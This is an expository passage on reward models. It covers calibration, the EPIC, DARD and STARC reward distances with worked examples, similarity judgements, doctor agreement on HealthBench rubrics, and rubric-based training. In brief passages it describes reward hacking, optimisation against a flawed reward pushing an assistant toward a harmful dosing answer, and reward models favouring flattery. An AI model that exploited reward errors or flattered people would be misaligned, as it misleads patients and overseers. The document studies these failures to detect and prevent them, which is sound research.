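*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four types of reward model that also estimate their own uncertainty. Those built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and they were slightly overconfident when they did favour one answer. Reward models in general may be less well calibrated than these, because the researchers chose training settings partly for good calibration, requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on a separate set of comparisons.

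Some results are much worse. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7% on RewardBench for a general language model with 32 billion parameters. The paper's training method reduced this to 10.6%, and a refined version to 5.2%, while accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*, because they measure how well the models sort answers into bad, normal and good, rather than how well they predict which of two answers people will choose.

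Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, leaving out one category of questions. Each remaining question has four answers, one of which is correct. They converted each model's scores into four probabilities and checked how often answers with a given probability were correct. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small mistake can ruin an answer in mathematics, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well there.

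The paper's method may have a weakness. Its formula divides each answer's score by the sum of all four scores, which agrees with Bradley-Terry only if "score" means the answer's strength, exp(r), and not r itself. If it means r, adding a constant to every score would change the probabilities, although it makes no difference to the preferences that the model predicts.

The target also differs from the one in the hospital example. A probability of 70% could mean that 70% of patients would prefer an answer, or that the answer has a 70% chance of being the correct one. If three patients in ten sensibly prefer a shorter answer, a reward model that predicts their choices well should give the longer one 70%. On a benchmark that counts the longer answer as correct, the same prediction would look underconfident. Developers need to decide which of these the probability should represent before they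 measure calibration.

### How much calibration is enough

Thies and colleagues suggest that an ECE above 0.1 for pairs is clearly poor, and *RewardUQ* used a limit of 0.05 when choosing settings. Both limits are reasonable rules of thumb, but neither is based on a decision that someone has to make using the probabilities.

Suppose the hospital can either send patients the answer that its reward model favours or first have a pharmacist check it against the alternative. The hospital loses 1 point for each check, which always finds the answer that patients prefer, and 8 points for sending the wrong answer. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the model favours the wrong answer is above 1/8, or 12.5%.

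In the test of 400 comparisons, the reward model put this chance at 10% for its 100 most confident predictions, so the hospital would send those answers unchecked, but the true chance was 25% and the pharmacist should have checked them. For the other 300, the predicted chance was 40% and the true chance 38%, so checking is right either way. A prediction of 10% leads to the wrong choice if it is more than 2.5 percentage points too low, whereas a prediction of 40% can be up to 27.5 points too high without changing the right choice. The hospital therefore needs predictions near 12.5% to be close to the true chance, and the ECE does not show whether they are, because it averages the errors over all predictions.

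The hospital also can't make this decision from a single answer's score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gaps between scores have meaning as probabilities. Developers who want to use single scores for safety checks have to first convert them into calibrated probabilities.

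## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A tolerance for the length penalty covers only one part of a reward model. Training uses the whole model, so developers would also like a single number that measures how far it is from what people want. Ideally, a small number would mean low regret, which is the true value developers lose by following a policy chosen with the reward model instead of the best policy.

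### Why subtracting scores fails

The obvious method, which can go wrong, is to subtract one reward from the other for every action and average the sizes of the differences. Take the robot that carries supplies between a storeroom and a ward. The table gives its true rewards, the true rewards after harmless shaping, and the true rewards with a plain bonus of 4 for every move that ends on the ward.

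| Move | True reward | With shaping | With a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom to ward | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Ward to storeroom | 2 | -2 | 2 |
| Wait on the ward | 1 | -1 | 5 |
| Wait in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns differ from the true rewards by 2 points on average, but only the bonus leads the robot to a worse policy, worth 3 instead of 5.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives more extreme examples. Multiplying a reward by a million produces one that is very far from the original but ranks policies in the same order. Multiplying the original by a millionth and by minus a millionth produces two rewards that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

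Developers could instead train a policy on the reward model and see how well it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is slow and can't distinguish a bad reward from a failure of training. This test can also miss errors. If patients prefer answer A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B, an assistant trained on it will still give A. The mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the assistant chooses C.

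### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the rewards directly, with a distance they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by putting each reward into a standard form that removes any shaping, a step called canonicalisation:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - γR(S,A,S')]

Here R(s,a,s') is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s', and γ is the discount factor. E is an average over states S and S' and an action A, each drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, adds the discounted average for leaving the next one, and subtracts a constant. Shaping changes both the reward for each move and these averages, and the changes cancel out in the standard form.

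For the robot, γ is 0.5 and we can give both places equal weight. Under the true rewards, the average for leaving either place is 1.5. Under the shaped rewards, it is 2.5 for the storeroom and -1.5 for the ward, or 0.5 overall. The move from storeroom to ward then has the same standard form in both cases:

True: 3 + (0.5 × 1.5) - 1.5 - (0.5 × 1.5) = 1.5

Shaped: 5 + (0.5 × -1.5) - 2.5 - (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5

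The other three moves also agree, at 0.5, -0.5 and -1.5.

Next, the user chooses a distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over it. Correlation ignores any positive rescaling. The last step converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 - ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of -1 gives 1. If ρ is 0.9, the distance is √(0.1/2) = √0.05, or about 0.22, so two reward functions can be highly correlated and still be some distance apart.

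With equal weight on the robot's four moves, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward. The reward with the plain bonus has a correlation of about 0.75 with the true reward and is at distance 0.36 from it. Without canonicalisation, the harmlessly shaped reward would be at distance 0.46, further from the true reward than the one with the harmful bonus.

### What an EPIC distance guarantees

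Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A be the best policy under reward R_A and π_B the best under R_B, and let G be a policy's expected total return, measured by R_A. Then:

G(π_A) - G(π_B) ≤ 16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D/(1 - γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures how large the rewards are. K measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents what the two policies do. If one policy makes the same move at every step and that move makes up only a quarter of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 4.

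The bound can be very loose. For the robot, K is 4. If we measure the size of the true rewards by their root mean square, about 1.87, the bound on the regret from the plain bonus is about 85. The actual regret is 2, and no policy can have a regret above 4. The bound falls below 4 only when the distance is below about 0.017, which requires a correlation above 0.999. The bound does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment, but it doesn't show how small the distance must be in practice.

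A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret either. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could guarantee this for every environment. For example, if the agent moves to a random state at each step whatever it does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero.

### The maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods, using data generated from the true reward. One method fitted the reward values directly, and another used comparisons between pairs of runs. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert behaviour. One version considered only the agent's state, while the other also considered its actions. The researchers built a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to be deliberately misleading.

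They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from a policy that moves at random, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
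|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | -5.19 | -6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | -5.47 | -6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | -5.57 | -5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | -30.7 | -29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | -30.4 | -29.1 |

The distances separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and so do the returns in the changed maze. This agreement is impressive because policies trained in the original maze run into the moved wall. Finer differences are less informative. In the changed maze, the reward learned from comparisons led to better policies than the true reward did, so the return also reflects how well training went.

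AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of -5.43 and -5.05, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the first policies made but not for the moves that new policies tried.

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The random policy seldom reaches that spot and the expert gains nothing by going there, so Mirage looks like the best of the five rewards on data from either policy. The mixture of the two goes round the wall and then wanders, so its data expose the fault. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rewards on data that cover all plausible transitions.

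### A rare answer that scores too high

The same thing can happen to the hospital. Suppose patients value answers A and B at 9 and 8, and the reward model scores both correctly. A new answer, D, tells the patient to double her dose. It is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The table shows how the test results depend on how often D occurs in the data, with the rest split equally between A and B.

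| Share of D | Average error | EPIC distance | Regret from choosing the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 9 |
| 1 in 3 | 3.3 | 0.95 | 9 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and so is the harm it can do. Only the test data differ.

A low enough average error would still rule out serious harm. Let ε be the average error and p the share of the rarest answer. If the reward model prefers a worse answer to the best one, its errors on those two answers must add up to at least the difference in their true values, which is the regret. Each of the two makes up at least p of the data, so:

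regret ≤ ε/p

When p is 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.001 guarantees only that regret is at most 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 9. To guarantee regret below 0.9, the developers would need an error below 0.00009. Whatever error they accept, regret can still be high if some answer is rare enough in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that a small enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still permit high regret.

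How much of that regret the hospital suffers depends on how hard it optimises. If the assistant drafts 10 answers and sends the top-scoring one, the chance that D is among the drafts is about 0.1%, but with 10,000 drafts it is 63%. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a general result for this method. By the reward model's own scores, the best of n drafts beats a random draft with probability n/(n + 1), while regret can grow roughly in proportion to the reward model's error times √n. The win rate can therefore rise while the answers get worse.

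A penalty for drifting from the starting policy also helps only if it is strong. With the standard penalty at a strength of 1, an assistant that initially gives answer D once in 10,000 times ends up giving it about 4 times in 10,000. At a strength of 0.1, it ends up giving D more than 80% of the time.

The direction of an error matters too. A score of -10 for D would be as wrong as a score of 10, but choosing the top-scoring answer would then cause no regret. Errors too small to put a bad answer on top can still do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling score for a bad answer can slow training, because the policy stalls near that answer on its way to a better one.

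A few errors in a reward function can produce a bad policy if they are in the wrong places. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests this in small worlds with six states and three actions, adding a bonus to just three transitions chosen to do damage. In three such cases, the best policy under the altered reward was only at the 12th, 17th or 19th percentile of true return.

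### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC covers more transitions, but some are moves that no agent could make, because it draws states independently when it removes shaping. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never been trained on such a move, so its value there is probably arbitrary.

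Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of what each action leads to:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - γR(S',A,S'')]

The formula has the same form as EPIC's, but S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is a state it could reach from s'. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

In one experiment with a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward fitted to known values had an average return of 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged 32.8. On data from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, but this small gap hardly reflects the large difference in return. The clearest case came from another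 simulation, where a reward equalled a shaped version of the true one for every possible move and returned noise for impossible moves. Its EPIC distance was 0.642 and its DARD distance was 0.

DARD's advantage depends on the environment staying much the same after testing, whereas EPIC is meant to cover changes such as a moved wall. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD does poorly in PointMaze, where an agent moves only slightly at each step. The moves that DARD compares therefore have nearly the same reward, and noise in the reward model is larger than the differences between them.

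### STARC and the two bounds on regret

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes every harmless change. Suppose a fair coin is tossed after each of a robot's moves, and we change the reward function by adding 100 points for heads and subtracting 100 for tails. The change averages to zero, so it can't affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

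Now suppose two rewards both include the coin. The first also adds 1 point for a helpful move and subtracts 1 for a harmful one, and the second does the reverse. They rank all policies in opposite orders, but the coin dominates the correlation between them. If helpful and harmful moves are equally common, and so are heads and tails, the correlation is about 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01.

This is consistent with EPIC's bound on regret, because the bound grows with the size of the rewards, and the coin makes them very large. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to the gap between the best policy and the worst, rather than the size of the rewards, because that is the loss developers care about. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. They also prove that it gives no lower bound, since some pairs of rewards have a positive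 EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment. DARD's inventors proved no regret bound for it, and impossible moves can still influence its final term.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the environment's actual dynamics. The first step removes both shaping and S'-redistribution, for instance with this formula:

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + γV(S')]

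V(s) is the expected future reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as moving at random, and the average is over the states S' that action a can lead to. Averaging over outcomes removes the coin's effect. The second step divides the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter. The third measures the distance d between the two standardised rewards, which is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

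Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's value under the true reward R₁ and the proxy R₂. Suppose training moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which the proxy rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U such that, for every such pair:

J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

In words, the loss of true value is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. There is also a positive constant L such that at least one pair of policies, again with π₂ rated at least as highly by the proxy, satisfies:

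J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

So if the STARC distance is large, some change that the proxy approves of would do damage. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards.

The result is strong, but the constants U and L matter when deciding whether a distance of 0.1 is close enough, and they depend on the environment. The lower bound also concerns the worst pair of policies, which training may never produce.

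### How well the distances predict results

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size in the same way. A different measure of size raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

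Larger environments require estimating the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.9, although the real distance is 0. They estimated the distance at 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a developer using a fixed threshold below 0.9 would have wrongly rejected the shaped reward.

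A more recent test is less encouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward as program code, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the code. The rewards were clearly related to the tasks' reference rewards, with EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 on one set of tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards. But robots trained on rewards closer to the reference did not perform better. The rank correlation between distance and performance was -0.08 on the first set and +0.08 on the second.

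This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which concern the best policy for each reward. The robots had limited training, so a reward that was easier to learn from could beat one closer to the reference. The researchers also measured distance only over transitions from competent policies, which would miss a fault like Mirage's. Distance seems useful for separating sensible rewards from useless ones, as in the maze, but much less useful for choosing among sensible ones.

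### When nobody has the true reward

The calculation is easy for a language model that answers one question at a time, because shaping only shifts all of a question's scores by the same constant, and canonicalisation means subtracting that question's average. If the conversation ends with the answer, the differences between EPIC, DARD and STARC also mostly disappear. With equal weight on A, B and C, the hospital's scores of 3, 1 and 0 have a correlation of about 0.93 with the patients' values of 9, 8 and 6, which gives a distance of 0.19.

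But a real hospital has no list of patients' values to put into the formula. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances when the true rewards are available, as they often are in simulations. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that extra training moved image-judging reward models closer to the known reward of simulated tasks. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC-like distances and STARC among ways to evaluate language reward models, but notes that the true reward is often unknown.

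One substitute for the true reward function is another reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces people and a smaller one learns to imitate it. Developers can then measure the small model's distance from the gold one. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the gold model is within 0.1 of the truth and the small model is within 0.2 of the gold one, the small model is within 0.3 of the truth. But nobody knows how far the gold model is from the truth.

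Developers can also compare reward models with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards, learned by different methods, is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but reward models often learn from similar preference data and so may share mistakes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a reward model built from explicit rules with several ordinary reward models. On answers from two of three language models, the rule-based model agreed with the ordinary ones about as closely as they agreed with each other. The paper warns that closer agreement need not mean better alignment, since models trained on preference data can reward flattery.

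Comparing reward models with people directly avoids this problem, but the target is usually narrower than a whole reward function. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures how far reward models' opinions are from those of survey respondents, using several standard distances between probability distributions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models' rankings of 7,530 items with human rankings. Such results also depend on the data. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' correlation with human ratings dropped significantly on answers that people considered about equally good. Training tends to leave a policy choosing among good answers, so agreement measured on a broad mixture of good and bad answers may overstate how well a reward model matches people on the choices the policy faces.

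Another approach assumes a distance instead of measuring it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a range of plausible true rewards around the learned one, and compares a policy with the best policy for each of them. Developers don't need to know the true reward, but they have to choose how wide the range is.

The remaining option is to keep asking people to judge the policy's current answers. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats each such judgement as a sample of the reward model's unknown error. The hospital could show pharmacists the trained assistant's highest-scoring answers after each round and retrain the reward model on their judgements. If the assistant had started telling patients to double their dose, the pharmacists would soon see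 it, even though a random sample of its earlier answers would almost certainly have missed it.

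## Similarity: features that have no agreed scale

Calculating the distances between reward functions requires numbers for what people want, and nobody has trustworthy numbers for tact. On the similarity reading, a model and its target share a feature like tact if people judge the two alike enough for the purpose.

### Loose and strict definitions

Khosrowi's T-shaped DNA junctions belong to a computer model that scientists use to predict, in broad terms, how strands of DNA displace one another. There is no agreed scale for measuring how close a junction is to being T-shaped, and identity requires a definition of "T-shaped". If the scientists call a junction T-shaped whenever one strand branches off another, they include junctions that lean too far to behave the same way. If they insist on exactly 90 degrees, they exclude junctions at 88 degrees that would have served just as well. They could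 keep adjusting the definition until it covered only the useful cases, but then it would only record judgements they had already made.

Khosrowi thinks it is better to ask two separate questions: how alike the junctions are, and whether that is alike enough for the prediction.

Tact has the same problem. A rule that counts an answer as tactful if it contains an apology would accept "I'm sorry you didn't read the leaflet", and one that forbids criticising the patient would exclude a gentle warning to someone who has been taking twice her dose.

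### Alike in what respect?

Goodman's complaint that anything is similar to anything else in some respect applies to single features as well as whole models. *Same but Different* (Poth, 2023) retells Goodman's example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about who owns them and where they are going. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. What counts as helpful also depends on who is asking. A patient may want a quick answer, a pharmacist a complete one and the hospital's lawyer a cautious one.

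Weisberg analysed similarity as shared features, hoping to answer critics such as Quine. Khosrowi objects that this analysis can be circular. Suppose the developers say that the hospital's reward model is similar to patients' preferences because the two share features, such as how they treat tact. If they then explain that sharing this feature means treating tact similarly, they have explained similarity in terms of similarity. Khosrowi credits the philosopher Eran Tal with a related objection. *On the similarity of features* (1988) had raised an early version against Tversky's theory, arguing that people identify features by judging what is similar to what.

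Khosrowi's solution is to accept similarity as one of several ways to share a feature, without trying to reduce it to something else. The similarity of two junctions may then be primitive, meaning that nothing simpler explains it. He argues that we still learn something from the claim that the DNA model needs similar junctions, namely which feature matters and that similarity is the right relation. Similarity is right here because T-shapedness is vague but well understood, and the scientists want only a rough prediction.

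This seems a reasonable place to stop, as long as people find it easier to compare single features than whole models. Nurses may well agree about how tactful an answer is when they can't agree about its overall quality. But, as with closeness, they have to judge its tact without first seeing the outcome.

### A red bus and a red phone box

A London bus and a phone box can be alike in colour without being the same shade of red. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto calls this likeness, and distinguishes it from partial identity, in which two things share some of exactly the same properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Parker's point that accounts like Weisberg's have difficulty with likeness because they count shared properties.

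A defender could say that the bus and the box share the property of being red. That turns similarity into partial identity, but the border of what counts as red is arbitrary, which was also a problem with the Froude number.

It is often hard to find anything in an answer that can be counted as even a rough measure of tact. One answer might ask a patient how she is coping with the pain, and another might correct her mistake without making her feel foolish. A nurse could find them equally tactful even though they share no phrase or technique.

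### Which country is most like Austria?

How similar two things seem can also depend on the other options available. Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, and the third option was Poland for one group and Norway for the other.

| Remaining option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the remaining option |
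|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary in similarity to Austria. Tversky explained this by proposing that people sort things into groups and then give more weight to the features they sorted by. When he asked other people to divide the four countries into pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the set included Poland, and 96% put Austria with Hungary if it included Norway. The shift in similarity judgments was unusually large for Austria, as the average across 20 comparisons of this kind was 9 percentage points.

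A more mundane explanation is that Sweden and Norway split the vote. Together they received 40% in the second group, while Sweden alone received 49% in the first. If so, most of Sweden's loss went to Norway, and the remaining difference is 9 points, or about three people in a group of 35.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this in preregistered studies. They repeated the experiment with countries on 198 Dutch students and 201 American online workers, and found average shifts of 7.8 and 4.4 points. Then they asked the same people to rank all three options. Vote-splitting can let Norway take first choices from Sweden, but it gives nobody a reason to rank Sweden below Hungary. In the rankings, the average shifts were -1.2 and +1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

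The results for drawings of faces were less consistent. The Dutch students showed no effect, while the American workers showed a 17.5-point effect even in their rankings. Pooling all four studies, Evers and Lakens found no reliable effect after removing vote-splitting. So the alternatives clearly affect which option people pick as most similar, but it is doubtful how much they change how similar things seem.

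Vote-splitting is reason enough for developers to be careful. Suppose 60% of patients prefer gentle wording and 40% prefer brisk wording. If the hospital shows them two gentle answers and a brisk one and asks which is best, the gentle answers may get 30% each, letting the brisk one win with 40%. The hospital can avoid this by asking patients to rank all the answers or to compare two at a time.

### Similarity as inference

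Tversky let the weights of features change with context but did not derive them from anything. Poth thinks this makes his theory too flexible, because one can adjust the weights to fit almost any result. She proposes to treat a judgement of similarity as an inference about which features are relevant, using Bayes' theorem:

P(feature | evidence) = P(evidence | feature) × P(feature) / P(evidence)

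The inference starts from a contrast class, the set of things that serve as background to the comparison. In an example Poth borrows from the philosopher Corinne Bloch-Mullins, the cost of living in Seattle is similar to that in New York if we compare them with all the world's cities, but not if we compare them only with other American cities.

Within the contrast class, rare features count for more. Suppose the hospital has 100 answers, and 50 are polite, 5 ask how the patient is coping, and 2 do both. If someone drew twice at random from the polite answers, putting the first one back, the chance of getting those 2 in a given order would be 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If they drew from the 5 that ask about coping, it would be 1 in 25. Drawing this pair is therefore 100 times as likely from the group with the rarer feature.

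Poth balances this with the starting probability, P(feature), which is higher for features that vary over a wider range. If politeness started out four times as probable as asking about coping because it takes more forms, asking about coping would still end up 25 times as probable as politeness.

The account explains why sharing an unusual kindness counts more toward the similarity of two answers than sharing the word "please". It also handles features that come in degrees better than Tversky's account, which treats features as either present or absent. But the evidence for the rule about range is weak. Poth relies on experiments by Robert Goldstone and colleagues, which showed only a slight preference, about 51% to 48.5%, according to Evers and Lakens. She also presents her view as a standard for how people should match features, and grants that it is disputed whether minds carry out such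 calculations.

Someone must still choose the contrast class. Answer A may be tactful compared with what other AI systems write but rather cold compared with what the best nurse on the ward would say. The hospital should tell its judges which comparison to make, or they will each choose their own.

### Collecting judgements

Strict and lenient nurses may score the same answer differently on a 1-to-10 scale for tact, but they can still agree when the developers ask which of two answers is more tactful. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is tactful enough to send.

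A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge, often a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the hospital's rubric gives 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for telling the patient to ask a pharmacist and 2 for tact. Answer A scores all 10 points, answer B loses only the points for tact and scores 8, and answer C, which is tactful but gives neither the warning nor the advice to ask a pharmacist, scores 2. The rubric makes the trade-off between these features explicit, but deciding whether an answer is tactful is still a judgement of similarity. The developers could break tact down into criteria such as "acknowledges the patient's worry" and "doesn't blame her".

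Developers can combine the methods. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that compares answers in pairs, using criteria adapted to the case, instead of scoring each answer alone. The paper presents this as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks with no checkable answer.

### What agreement can show

If judgement is the only standard for tact, the reward model can be tested only against people, who disagree with each other. Some of their agreement is also luck. Suppose two nurses agree on 80% of pairs. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

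κ = (observed - expected)/(1 - expected) = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6

The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance. Suppose the nurses judge single answers instead, and each calls 90% of them tactful. They would then agree by chance on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is -0.11.

People often treat agreement between humans as the most that a model can achieve, but whether it is depends on why they disagree. Suppose first that every pair has a correct verdict and that each nurse finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

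p² + (1 - p)² = 0.8

This gives p of about 0.89. A perfect reward model would therefore agree with each nurse on 89% of pairs, more often than the nurses agree with each other. A model that agreed with each nurse on only 80% would be about as accurate as a nurse.

Now suppose that the nurses always agree on 60% of pairs and that the other 40% are matters of taste, on which each nurse is equally likely to choose either option. They agree on half of those, so their overall agreement is again 80%. But here we can't expect any model to agree with a nurse on more than 80% of new pairs, and on the matters of taste there is no correct verdict for it to learn.

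The developers can tell these cases apart by asking ten nurses about each pair. If the disagreements are random slips, most pairs will split about nine to one. If they are matters of taste, some pairs will be unanimous and others will split nearly evenly. More judges also help with slips, since a majority of three such nurses would be right about 96% of the time. Adding judges doesn't correct errors they all share, such as a preference for flattery.

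### Doctors and their rubrics

Some of the best evidence on how well people agree about such criteria comes from medicine. HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) consists of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A language model applies the rubrics. To check the model's grading, the researchers had doctors judge whether answers met 34 criteria that recur across conversations. The doctors gave 60,896 verdicts.

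They measured agreement by macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of criteria that both judges marked as met, divided by the sum of the numbers that each judge marked as met. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". If a doctor marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and a grader marks all 100 as met, they agree 80% of the time. But F1 is 160/180 = 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

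GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the doctors. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written summaries of medical information, repeated the check on a sample of 6,200 verdicts and got 0.707.

Whether that is good depends on how well doctors agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compared doctors and language models on 52 cases from the original. The doctors' macro-F1 with one another was 0.728, while language models applying the rubrics in English reached about 0.67. On 911 criteria in the Japanese version, two doctors had a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51. Each agreed better with the adjudicated verdicts (0.858 and 0.898) than with the other doctor. This could be because some of their disagreements were slips, but the adjudicated verdicts may also be partly based on the doctors' own.

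Even moderate disagreements about single criteria can add up. When the two doctors applied the same rubric to the same answer, their total scores differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. A developer therefore can't conclude much from a small difference in score on one conversation, although averages over thousands of conversations are steadier.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) made a larger comparison in Chinese. Groups of 90 and 45 doctors each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers from 11 language models, and their average macro-F1 was 0.772. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in only about 6% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, but in more than 28% for two others. Average agreement can therefore look good even when doctors hardly agree about a large group of answers, and a reward model's score on those answers deserves less trust.

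### Training on rubrics

Developers now also use rubrics as rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes them using rubrics on tasks where no checker for right answers exists, and alongside checkers on other tasks, for instance to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 medical questions. Another language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to score the trained model's answers. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10.

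In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which doctors' rubrics existed, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

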